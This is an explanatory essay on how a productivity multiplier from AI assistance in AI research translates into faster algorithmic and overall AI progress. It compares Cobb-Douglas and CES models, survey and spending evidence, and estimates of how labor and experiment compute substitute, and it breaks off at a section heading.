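# Converting an AI research labor multiplier into a rate of algorithmic progress

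## What a labor multiplier is and how it feeds into progress

AI companies use their own models to do part of the research that produces the next models. A labor multiplier is the factor by which this help raises the effective amount of research labor, compared with the same staff working without AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a staff survey in which the reported productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was roughly 4x. If AI really makes researchers four times as productive, how much faster do their algorithms improve?

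If AI made researchers four times as productive, algorithmic progress would probably speed up by a good deal less than four times, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and being more productive doesn't give them more chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold speedup of everyone would make algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would then be about 1.75 times as fast, since some of it comes from larger training runs rather than research. Other models give different answers for the same 4x, partly because people disagree about how research works and partly because they mean different things by "4x".

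### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a company needed 100 units of compute last year to train a model of a certain ability and needs 25 today, its algorithms have become four times as efficient. Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress, which is why Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

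Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a survey of forecasters, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the example of a model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using algorithms that need half as much compute to reach the same performance. The new model has four times the effective compute, meaning that a team using the old algorithms would need four times the predecessor's training compute to match it.

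Effective compute is the product of several factors, so its yearly growth is the product of their growth rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5x), growing investment (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x) to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

A multiplier on this kind of rate acts on the exponent. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year, doubling the rate makes them 9 times as efficient every year rather than 6, because the company makes two years of progress in one. METR used the same convention when it asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration, which it defined as six years of growth in effective compute within two years.

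Measurements of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress mostly fall between 3x and 10x. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025, as cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarizes a statistical analysis of benchmark scores and training compute that put the rate at about 6x. The full paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also estimates the rate directly from individual models, which gives values from 2x to 400x with a median near 10x, but it describes this method as quite unreliable. Ho's best guess is 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

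The spread is this wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, which leaves a handful of usable data points. The choice of measure also matters. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5x a year. That figure is based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. The 2.5x figure therefore leaves out improvements in that stage.

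*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the other extreme. Its figure measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of larger models, so the figure may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

Some innovations help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If a company adopts this design once and then scales up its training, measured efficiency keeps rising without any new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a large effect of this kind in experiments.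 The advantage of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, over an older design grew from 6.3x to 26x as training compute rose thirtyfold. The experiments were small, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect at the frontier remains uncertain. To the extent that the effect holds there, part of the measured 3x to 10x comes from bigger training runs, and more productive researchers would not speed that part up. Davidson thinks the distortion is minor for AI companies, guessing that they measure their progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much.

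### Four meanings of "4x"

Greenblatt distinguishes four quantities that a claim of "4x productivity" could refer to.

A serial labor multiplier of 4 means that AI assistance is worth as much as having everyone work four times faster without AI. The speedup covers meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt describes the multiplier as the speedup at which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having staff who work that much faster without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold serial multiplier to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days while one day passes outside.

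A parallel labor multiplier of 4 means that AI assistance is worth as much as having a staff four times the size, with the same mix of skills and knowledge of the company, working at normal speed without AI. This is worth less than a serial multiplier of 4, because people working on the same problem partly duplicate each other's work and must keep each other informed, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Models account for this by raising the parallel multiplier to a power λ, called the parallel exponent. If λ = 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, quadrupling the staff has the same effect as doubling the original staff's speed.

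The speedup on current tasks measures how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. It tends to be high because people take on work that AI has made quick to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project, where AI does not help, and 4 hours having a model build dashboards that would have taken her 124 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's output would have taken 160 hours, so her speedup is 4x. But she would never have built the dashboards by hand, and if they matter little to the project, her research is going no faster than before.

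METR looked for this gap in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked for the change in speed and, in three different wordings, for the change in the value of the work. The median speed gain was 3x, while the median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The ratio between the speed and value answers is therefore more informative than either answer alone.

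Holding the task fixed avoids the problem of shifting work but covers only one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because both groups had AI, this result compares two models and is not a labor multiplier, which compares work with AI to work without it.

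The last kind of measure is the share of work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one for AI research and development. If AI does three quarters of the work, people get through four times as much only if that work used to take up three quarters of their time, now takes none of it, and is work they would have done anyway. In practice, people spend hours instructing and checking the models, and much of the automated work is new and marginal. Greenblatt thinks that, on some ways of counting, AI doing 90 percent of the work is far less useful than a tenfold serial multiplier.

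A survey result of "4x" means little without the wording of the question, and even careful wording may not settle what respondents meant. METR asked a serial question, how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and a parallel one, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have had to hire. If extra copies get in each other's way, the parallel question should give a larger multiplier. METR found no clear sign of that, which suggests that respondents were reporting a general impression of usefulness both times.

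### From labor to research effort

The serial multiplier is the cleanest starting point for a conversion. The first step is to convert it into a gain in research effort, which models represent as a single quantity combining labor and experiment compute. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, excluding final training runs and running AI assistants. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running.

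Economists describe such dependence with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output from a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose a bakery adds 10 percent more bakers, buys no new ovens and makes about 5 percent more bread. The elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 for large changes too, it works as an exponent, so four times as many bakers make 4^0.5 = 2 times as much bread. The labor exponent a is the elasticity of research effort with respect to serial labor, with compute fixed.

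Whether the exponent a stays constant depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, because once there are enough bakers to keep every oven full, another baker adds almost nothing. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because a bakery short of one can use the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily inputs replace each other. If bakers' wages rise by one percent relative to the price of ovens, a bakery that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of ovens to bakers by σ percent. At σ = 0 the proportions never change, as in a fixed recipe. At σ = 1 the exponent a is constant however much labor grows. Between 0 and 1 the inputs are complements, and a shrinks as labor outgrows compute, so each further increase in the labor multiplier adds less to progress. Above 1 they are substitutes, and plentiful labor can largely make up for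 scarce compute.

The two elasticities are easy to confuse. The labor exponent a describes how much a small increase in labor helps now, while σ describes how that benefit changes as labor grows much larger. Two people who agree on the current value of a can still disagree widely about the effect of a tenfold multiplier if they assume different values of σ.

### From research effort to algorithms

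Most models of the next link use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, dS/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time, and R is research effort. (A constant that only sets the units is left out.) The exponent λ shrinks the contribution of effort added in parallel. The exponent β, idea difficulty, determines how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by S makes its role visible, since the left side then becomes the proportional growth rate, which is what "3x a year" describes:

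(dS/dt)/S = R^λ / S^β

With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort can sustain, while with β = 0 past progress has no effect. Steady growth under a positive β therefore requires growing research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this has been normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. When efficiency S and research effort R both grow steadily, S grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is called the return to research, r. At r = 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency once.

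A sudden rise in the labor multiplier therefore speeds up algorithmic progress immediately, but the speedup fades unless research effort keeps growing faster than before. Greenblatt's 2.15x is an estimate of the immediate effect, and he explicitly ignores diminishing returns.

The exponent λ corrects for duplicated work, so it does not apply to a serial multiplier, which makes researchers faster without adding more of them. If every person and every experiment ran twice as fast, progress would also be twice as fast, with no added duplication. Greenblatt reasons this way and uses only the labor exponent to account for the shortfall when people speed up but experiments do not.

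### From algorithms to overall AI progress

Faster algorithmic progress speeds up overall AI progress only in proportion to the share that comes from algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, his 2.15x speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress about 1.75x as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

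Algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, depends on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of training compute at about 4x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, their share is 44 percent, and the same 2.15x yields an overall speedup of 1.5x. If they improve 10x a year, their share is 62 percent and the overall speedup is 1.7x.

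The calculation can also be done in reverse. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and infers that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to 2 to 3. Assuming that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, she squares the wider range to get a labor multiplier of roughly 4 to 9, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Notation

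From here on the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Algorithmic efficiency: the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability |
| R | Research effort, formed from labor and experiment compute |
| a | Labor exponent: percentage rise in R from one percent more serial labor, with compute fixed |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute |
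| ρ | Another way to write substitution, with σ = 1/(1−ρ); negative for complements |
| λ | Parallel exponent: the discount on effort added side by side |
| β | Idea difficulty: how fast improvements become harder to find |
| r | Return to research, λ/β |

Papers do not use these symbols consistently. Cunningham and colleagues write A for algorithmic efficiency, and so does *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). The latter's equation has the same shape as Jones's but uses spending on experiment compute in place of R above, so its λ describes the effect of that spending and cannot be applied to researchers. Some papers use α for the labor exponent. In work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, α and β are usually the exponents on those two quantities and are unrelated to research labor or the difficulty of finding ideas.

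## The view that progress rises as a fixed power of labor

The simplest way to combine labor with compute is to give each a fixed exponent:

R = L^a · C^(1−a)

Here R is research effort, L is serial labor and C is experiment compute. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Its elasticity of substitution σ is 1, so the labor exponent a stays the same however much labor grows. If AI multiplies serial labor by m and compute stays fixed, research effort becomes m^a times as large. The rate of algorithmic progress also becomes m^a times as large, until ideas become harder to find.

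The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt, in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, assumes that X times the working speed and X times the experiment compute together make research X times faster. He sets aside the fact that X times as many chips are somewhat less useful than chips running X times faster, which he thinks makes little difference. The remaining choice is how to split the total exponent of 1 between labor and compute.

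In this function the gains from labor and compute multiply, so the proportional gain from a labor multiplier doesn't depend on how many chips a company has. But Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy more compute for them. If labor and experiment compute both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, and the labor multiplier accounts for only part of that speedup. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula in this way and credits AI itself with less than half of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year.

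### Why the form might fit over moderate ranges

People who use this function generally don't think it holds at every scale. Greenblatt relies on it for increases of less than about 30x in either input and says the true relationship might be quite different over several orders of magnitude. Thomas Kwa uses the same form in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), arguing that the ratio of effective labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he forecasts. He expects a different function to give similar results over that range, except in the runs where automation is fastest.

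Greenblatt and Lifland note in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, and 2025. If labor and compute were useful only in a narrow range of proportions, the field should have left that range long ago, and one of the two inputs should have stopped mattering.

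The argument is weaker if useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers may learn little about a frontier language model from a test that was informative about a 2012 network. In that case, the number of useful experiments has grown far less than ten-million-fold, and the historical data cover a much narrower range of the function. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute.

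### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt sets the labor exponent at 0.55 and the compute exponent at 0.45. A serial labor multiplier of 4 then gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

times the algorithmic progress. Weighting algorithms at two thirds of overall progress, and larger training runs at one third, turns this into the overall speedup of 1.75x.

Doubling overall progress takes more labor than one might guess. The algorithmic part would have to go 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. The labor multiplier that achieves this is 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. (Anthropic had implied a far higher threshold, which Greenblatt disputes.)

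He is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. Repeating the calculation at both ends of that range gives:

| Labor exponent a | Algorithmic progress at a 4x multiplier | Overall progress at a 4x multiplier | Multiplier that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

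At the top of the range, a true 4x multiplier would already have more than doubled the pace of AI progress. At the bottom, it would have raised the pace by about a third, and doubling the pace would take a multiplier five times as large.

### How much of progress comes from algorithms

Greenblatt's share of two thirds for algorithms implies that they contribute twice as much growth as training compute in log terms, so their yearly growth factor must be the square of compute's. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year since 2010. Algorithms would then have to become 16 to 25 times as efficient every year, well above the roughly 6x in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

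The weight on algorithmic progress matters less than the exponent, though. If algorithms improve 6x a year and training compute grows 4x, that weight is 56 percent. At that weight, a labor multiplier of 4 speeds up overall progress by 1.65x, and a multiplier of about 6.4 doubles its rate.

Two thirds would also be about right if training runs now grow more slowly, at around 2.5x a year. There is some sign of this. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains in capability. He said that more efficient training lets models become more capable with the same compute or even less. This is a company's description of its own work and includes no figure, but it suggests a larger share for algorithms.

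Algorithms' share of progress also rises as AI speeds up research. In Greenblatt's example, algorithms account for two thirds of progress before the speedup and about four fifths after it, because training runs keep growing at the same pace.

A fixed split could still mislead if new algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where capability equals min(S, T) · T, where S is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As long as S is below T, better algorithms raise capability proportionally. Once S exceeds T, further improvements add nothing until training compute increases, and a weighted average would overstate what faster research achieves. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and if compute stopped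 growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

### Where the exponent comes from

Greenblatt presents his exponent of 0.55 as a judgment, and Kwa's parameters for METR's model are educated guesses drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. The two labor exponents aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt's applies to serial labor and Kwa's to parallel labor. If λ is 0.5, Greenblatt's 0.55 on serial labor is equivalent to 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28 on headcount. With his compute exponent of 0.45, labor then has about 38 percent of the combined exponents on labor and compute. That is only slightly above Kwa's range of 12 to 35 percent, so much of the apparent disagreement is about what each of them counts as labor.

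A company's spending offers a less subjective estimate. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort as cheaply as possible and pays p_L for a unit of labor and p_C for a unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labor must add as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute, since otherwise the company could save money by shifting a dollar from one to the other. If μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort, this means

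p_L = μ · ∂R/∂L and p_C = μ · ∂R/∂C

where ∂R/∂L is the effort that one more unit of labor adds. In the Cobb-Douglas function, ∂R/∂L = a·R/L. Multiplying the price of labor by its quantity gives the company's total spending on labor:

p_L · L = μ · a · R

Similarly, its spending on compute is μ · (1−a) · R. Spending on labor and compute adds up to μ · R, so labor's share is a. A company that spends 40 percent of its research budget on staff and 60 percent on experiments would have a labor exponent of 0.4.

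Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, this puts the exponent a at 0.33, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and a multiplier of 4 would raise algorithmic progress by only about 1.6x. Some of the remaining cost is for final training runs rather than experiments, but probably not enough to matter, since final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

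There is a bigger problem with taking the share at face value. Salaries buy more people, and the exponent a describes people who work faster. Greenblatt and Lifland observe that AI companies effectively can't pay for faster or much better employees. The salary share therefore tells us about headcount, which counts for less because people duplicate each other's work. With headcount N, the function becomes

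R = N^(λa) · C^(1−a)

These exponents sum to less than 1, and labor's share of spending is its exponent divided by that sum, λa / (λa + 1 − a). If λ is 0.5, a labor share of one third implies a = 0.5. The spending data could therefore support a serial exponent close to Greenblatt's 0.55, if duplication of effort does lower λ to about 0.5.

Once AI assistants do part of the research, the cost of running them should be counted as labor, but a labor share calculated from salaries leaves it out. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running these assistants, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of labor's share from before that growth may already be too low.

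The derivation also assumes that companies have reached the cheapest mix of inputs. A company that is doubling its staff every year or waiting for chips it has already ordered may be far from that mix. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth, but the company's beliefs can be wrong.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the exponent's current value. Labor's share of spending equals the labor exponent in any function where doubling all the inputs doubles the output, including those where the exponent falls as labor grows. A salary share of one third is therefore not evidence that the exponent is fixed.

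A survey could test that idea more directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If the exponents are fixed, the gain from doubling both should equal the product of the gains from doubling each alone. Suppose managers expect 1.2x from doubling researchers, 1.4x from doubling compute, and 1.7x from doubling both. The product of the separate gains is 1.68x, so a power law fits well. If they instead expect 2x from doubling both, the inputs are complements, since each is worth more when the other grows too.

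### The slow corporations thought experiment

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question from the opposite direction, by asking what would happen if researchers became slower. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
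| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Like a frontier company that has hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a human, so each does 50 years of work in a calendar year. SlowCorp is the reverse case, in which people have only a week to use the same compute.

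Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would get very little done, and that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he infers that AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is around 20x.

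This is close to what his exponent of 0.55 gives. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the serial speed and 50 times the staff. At the harsh parallel exponent of 0.3 that the thought experiment allows for, the extra staff multiply labor by another 3.2, for a total of about 160 times the labor. Raising 160 to the power 0.55 gives about 16x, and better researchers could plausibly account for the rest. If the exponent on labor were 0.3 instead of 0.55, the speedup would be less than 5x. SlowCorp, which has about 160 times less labor than NormalCorp, would also be less than 5 times slower. If that seems implausibly mild, it is a reason to prefer a higher exponent.

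Both steps go well beyond the 30x range in which Greenblatt trusts his formula. Other estimates for full automation are lower. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which lists a simple Cobb-Douglas model among its methods, gives a median of 8x relative to progress in 2020–2024, with a range of 2x to 32x.

### Does a slowdown predict a speedup?

The inference holds only if the effects of losing and gaining labor are roughly symmetric. Greenblatt and Lifland tried to correct for some obvious asymmetries. They cut SlowCorp's headcount only 5-fold while raising AutomatedCorp's 50-fold, because extra staff get in each other's way more as a company grows. They concede that a week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish anything, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks or ignoring start-up costs. Another asymmetry that matters is that SlowCorp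 loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp gains many more of a kind that NormalCorp already has a few of.

A harder objection is that NormalCorp may have chosen its mix of labor and compute well. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would add little. Complementary inputs behave this way. Suppose that labor and compute matter equally at today's mix and that σ is about 0.7. Then dividing labor by 160 would make progress nearly 40 times slower, but multiplying it by 160 would make progress only about 4 times faster. Someone could therefore accept the claim about SlowCorp and still expect only a small speedup at AutomatedCorp.

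They reply that today's mix isn't special. Companies can't buy faster researchers, so they never chose the current speed of human thought as the best match for their chips. The reply uses the example of aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans, have researchers only as good as our median ones, and own the same amount of compute. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, and their AutomatedCorp would look much like our NormalCorp. If they concluded that faster researchers would barely help, they would be wrong. On this argument, we should expect the same kind of gain unless we have evidence that our position differs from the aliens'.

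Real AI companies compete hard for chips, and their researchers want more compute than they get. The aliens would presumably struggle to keep their chips busy, although they could use some for automated searches over designs. This suggests that compute is scarcer relative to labor for us than for them, and that we would gain less from faster researchers than they would.

SlowCorp may also struggle partly because it has to use methods that people developed for a very different ratio of chips to researchers. It has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. A field that had always had so few researchers and so many chips would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day. Such a field would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is hard to say by how much, and the tenfold figure depends on that guess.

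Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would be a disaster and faster ones nearly useless therefore has to explain why extra speed stops helping much so close to human speed. Scarce compute is a possible explanation, and the thought experiment can't rule it out.

### A power law never levels off

With an exponent of 0.55 and the same chips, every tenfold increase in labor makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. A hundredfold increase gives 13x, and a millionfold increase gives about 2,000x. Researchers never run out of compute to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* lists a maximum speed for every case except Cobb-Douglas, even when the inputs are only slightly complementary.

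The same problem arises with labor and compute reversed. Kwa reports that Eli Lifland objected to the Cobb-Douglas form because it allows infinite progress from infinite compute with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, instead treats labor and compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of −0.15. Kwa didn't find the implication so absurd, since unlimited compute might let developers reach superintelligence within days or weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years.

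That defense doesn't easily extend to unlimited labor. AutomatedCorp already has only one H100 for each researcher. With a hundred times as many researchers, each would have a hundredth of a chip, yet the power law would still predict the same proportional gain as for the previous hundredfold increase. Very good researchers could get more out of each experiment and learn more from theory, but at some point they would presumably be waiting for experiments to finish.

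## The view that experiment compute limits what extra labor adds

A model can include this waiting by letting the labor exponent shrink as labor outgrows compute. The usual choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (a · L^ρ + (1−a) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C are multiples of the labor and experiment compute a company has now, so L, C and research effort R all start at 1. When labor and compute are complements, σ = 1/(1−ρ) is below 1, so ρ is negative. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the power law with fixed exponents.

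If AI multiplies labor by m while compute stays the same, the labor exponent becomes

a·m^ρ / (a·m^ρ + 1 − a)

At m = 1, the exponent equals a. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it falls to 0.36 at four times the labor and to 0.14 at a hundred times. At a hundred times the labor, a further 10 percent adds only about 1.3 percent to research effort.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose compute stays at 1 and labor grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets ever closer to zero, the labor term vanishes, and research effort approaches

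R_max = (1−a)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (a = 0.5) this is 2^(−1/ρ), which gives the following ceilings:

| ρ | σ | Research effort at 100x labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10x | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |

The ceiling limits the speed of algorithmic progress, so algorithms can still improve indefinitely, but adding researchers can't push the rate above the ceiling. At a labor multiplier of 4, the ceiling still has little effect. With equal weights, progress speeds up by 2x under the power law, 1.9x at ρ = −0.2 and 1.6x at ρ = −1.

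The ceiling also depends on how much labor matters today. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 7.4x with Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, but 2.8x with an exponent of one third, which is the value you get by taking research salaries at face value.

If compute changes too, the ceiling is (1−a)^(1/ρ) · C. Ten times as many chips would raise it tenfold, and so would learning ten times as much from each chip. Much of the disagreement about compute limits is about whether AI researchers could learn that much more from each chip.

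### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI used the CES function to argue that a shortage of compute would soon limit what abundant AI labor could add. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital was 0.7. Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that it implies a maximum speedup of about 6x. He understands that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

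Factories are a weak guide to AI research, but AI companies do appear to depend heavily on experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to estimate that final training runs took 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The share at OpenAI was about 10 percent in 2024. Not all of the remainder paid for experiments, since companies also generate training data and train models that they never release, but most of the money went to working out what to train.

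Like the salary share, these figures describe only today's mix and are not evidence about σ.

For more direct testimony, the research group Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers imagined that their company had replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on going faster. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

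Their estimates of the effect still differed widely. The last two columns of this table show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go:

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x to 3x | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3x | less than from fixing all bugs (1.5x to 2x) | more than from fixing all bugs |
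| 3 | 20x | 2x to 4x | 10x |
| 4 | 2.5x to 10x | 2x to 5x | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3x to 10x | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

These answers imply rough values of ρ. If algorithms contribute two thirds of progress, a threefold overall speedup means algorithms improve four times as fast. At a parallel exponent of 0.5, the 30 copies count as about 5.5, so the scenario multiplies serial labor by about 164. With equal weights, the CES function turns 164 times the labor into four times the progress when ρ is about −0.4, which happens to match the manufacturing estimate. A tenfold overall speedup would need 14.5 times the algorithmic progress, slightly more than even a fixed exponent of 0.5 would give.

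The five people mostly agreed on the constraint, but their answers cover nearly the whole range of views in the dispute. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. None had experience of a company like the one in the scenario.

### Estimating σ from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from the behavior of AI companies. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that minimizes its costs will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of its response depends on how well compute can substitute for labor.

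Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labor. At σ = 1 the company doubles its compute per researcher, and the split of its budget doesn't change. At σ = 0.5 it buys only 41 percent more compute per researcher, so compute takes a smaller share of the budget. At σ = 2 it buys four times as much, and compute's share grows. For the CES function, the exact relationship is

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(p_L/p_C) + constant

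where p_L and p_C are the prices of labor and compute. Plotting compute per worker against relative prices, both in logarithms, should therefore give a line with slope σ.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from four companies: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Staff numbers came from the data provider PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They pieced together the other wages from job postings, visa records and sites such as Glassdoor. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per unit of computation of the chips each company was probably using.

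Research compute is the weakest variable because nobody publishes it. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. The paper applies that ratio to every company and year, estimating research compute as a third of Epoch AI's estimate of training compute.

With compute and labor as the two inputs, the estimate of σ is 2.58. That would make them strong substitutes, so compute would not put a ceiling on what extra labor could add.

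The paper then tries a different second input, in case useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run:

E = x · C/T

T is the compute used for training, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn everything they need from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The relationship to estimate becomes

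ln(C/L) = σ · ln(p_L/p_C) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is exactly 0, extra labor without extra experiments adds nothing, so a labor multiplier of 4 would not speed up algorithmic progress at all. Even the most pessimistic of Forethought's interviewees expected some speedup.

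### Why one modeling choice reverses the result
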